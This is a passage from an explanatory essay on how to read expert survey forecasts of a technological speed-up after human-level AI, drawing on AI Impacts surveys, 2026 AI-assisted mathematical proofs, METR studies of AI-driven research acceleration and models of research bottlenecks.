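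The speed-up question exists only in the first format, which gives respondents fixed periods and asks for probabilities. The alternative would ask how many years after HLMI a dramatic speed-up becomes as likely as not. The existing medians, read as one person's view, imply between eleven and twelve years. If the alternative format halved that, as it halved the time to HLMI, the answer would be about six years. This is a guess, since AI Impacts hasn't reported such an experiment, but it suggests how much could depend on the format.

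Wording doesn't always have such large effects. AI Impacts asked the extinction question in four ways in 2023, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. It also tested its questionnaire on people who said aloud what they thought each question meant, which should have caught the worst misunderstandings. But the speed-up question has had only one wording, and repeating it can't reveal a framing effect, because the effect would be the same every time. The stable medians are therefore weak evidence that a different wording would also produce answers near 20% and 80%.

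### The respondents as forecasters

The respondents are experts in AI research. How fast technology would improve after HLMI also depends on investment, construction, regulation and the pace of laboratory work, which are closer to economics than to machine learning. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of these non-technical factors. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most of the group shares.

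One forecast about mathematics gives some idea of the respondents' record. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. On 20 November 2026, about three years after the survey, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

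The survey's milestone required AI to solve the problem with no further human input, and the Riemann proof did not meet that condition. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

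An earlier result comes closer. In September 2026 OpenAI resolved another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with 10,000 autonomous AI agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents. The agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to the OpenAI account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

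Whether this met the condition depends on what the direction involved and on a dispute over earlier work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on the problem, using AI tools including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions, and he says it did not answer that question.

Even without a clear case of AI working alone, 2050 now looks much too late. One surprise doesn't discredit a probabilistic forecast, of course. Someone who gave the milestone the same chance every year, reaching 50% after 27 years, would have put the probability of seeing it within three years at

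1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%,

which is unlikely but far from impossible.

Other experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that a separate panel made in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

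Respondents' errors about how soon AI would be able to do something do not show that their speed-up medians are also too low. The speed-up question is about what happens to the rest of technology once AI can already do everything. A researcher could be wrong by decades about the date of HLMI and right about its consequences, or the other way round. Respondents have no track record of predicting those consequences, because nobody has yet seen HLMI.

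Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues they are still worth collecting because any policy on AI already relies on guesses about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

Since the 2023 survey, other groups have studied acceleration more directly. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029.

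METR defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach a given performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

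The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' median, which barely changed at 20.5%.

The experts' 20% matches the survey's two-year median only by coincidence. METR asked about a threefold change rather than a dramatic one such as tenfold, set a calendar deadline and did not require HLMI. There were also only eight experts, so the median could have moved noticeably if one or two had answered differently.

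By the autumn of 2026, some acceleration in AI development could be measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models, and on about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

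*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The assessment makes it more plausible that AI can speed up its own development, and it shows this happening before HLMI. But neither study tests the speed-up question, because both measure progress in AI, while AI Impacts asked about technology across the world. Suppose AI accounts for 5% of all technological improvement. If AI improves twice as fast and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by 5%. If AI improves ten times as fast, the overall rate rises by 45%, far short of tenfold. The rest would have to come from better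 AI speeding up work in other fields.

### From faster AI to faster technology

In its 2025 study, METR briefly argues that a threefold acceleration in AI progress might show that AI systems were having "truly transformative effects on R&D productivity", and that those effects could spread quickly to other parts of the economy. This is plausible, since a system that can design experiments, write software and interpret results for AI research could do much the same for chemistry or engineering. HLMI would go further, because machines could then also build the laboratories and run the equipment more cheaply than people.

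An argument against rapid spread starts from the fact that research needs more than researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of AI research in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and a tenfold increase takes about 66 times as much. If computing power also grows tenfold, ten times the labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that counting the added computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

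Tadepalli's model is about AI research, where a company can buy more of the scarce input. Other fields depend on things that are harder to expand, such as clinical trials, test flights and factories. If a tenth of a project's duration is waiting that machines can't shorten, the project can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly machines do the rest. Mathematics involves almost no such waiting, so the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of how fast medicine or energy technology could improve.

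The forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed about how likely faster AI progress was to cause extreme events. METR asked them about four such events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups remained far apart even when METR told them to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times faster. Superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention, while the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived and would change energy use massively.

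Physical delays are a stronger objection to a speed-up within two years than to one within thirty. Suppose a new drug takes eight years from discovery to approval, and HLMI allows the world to develop ten times as many drugs at once. Approvals per year would barely change for eight years and then rise tenfold. A respondent who expects most technologies to face similar delays could give the speed-up a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty, without doubting what the machines can do.
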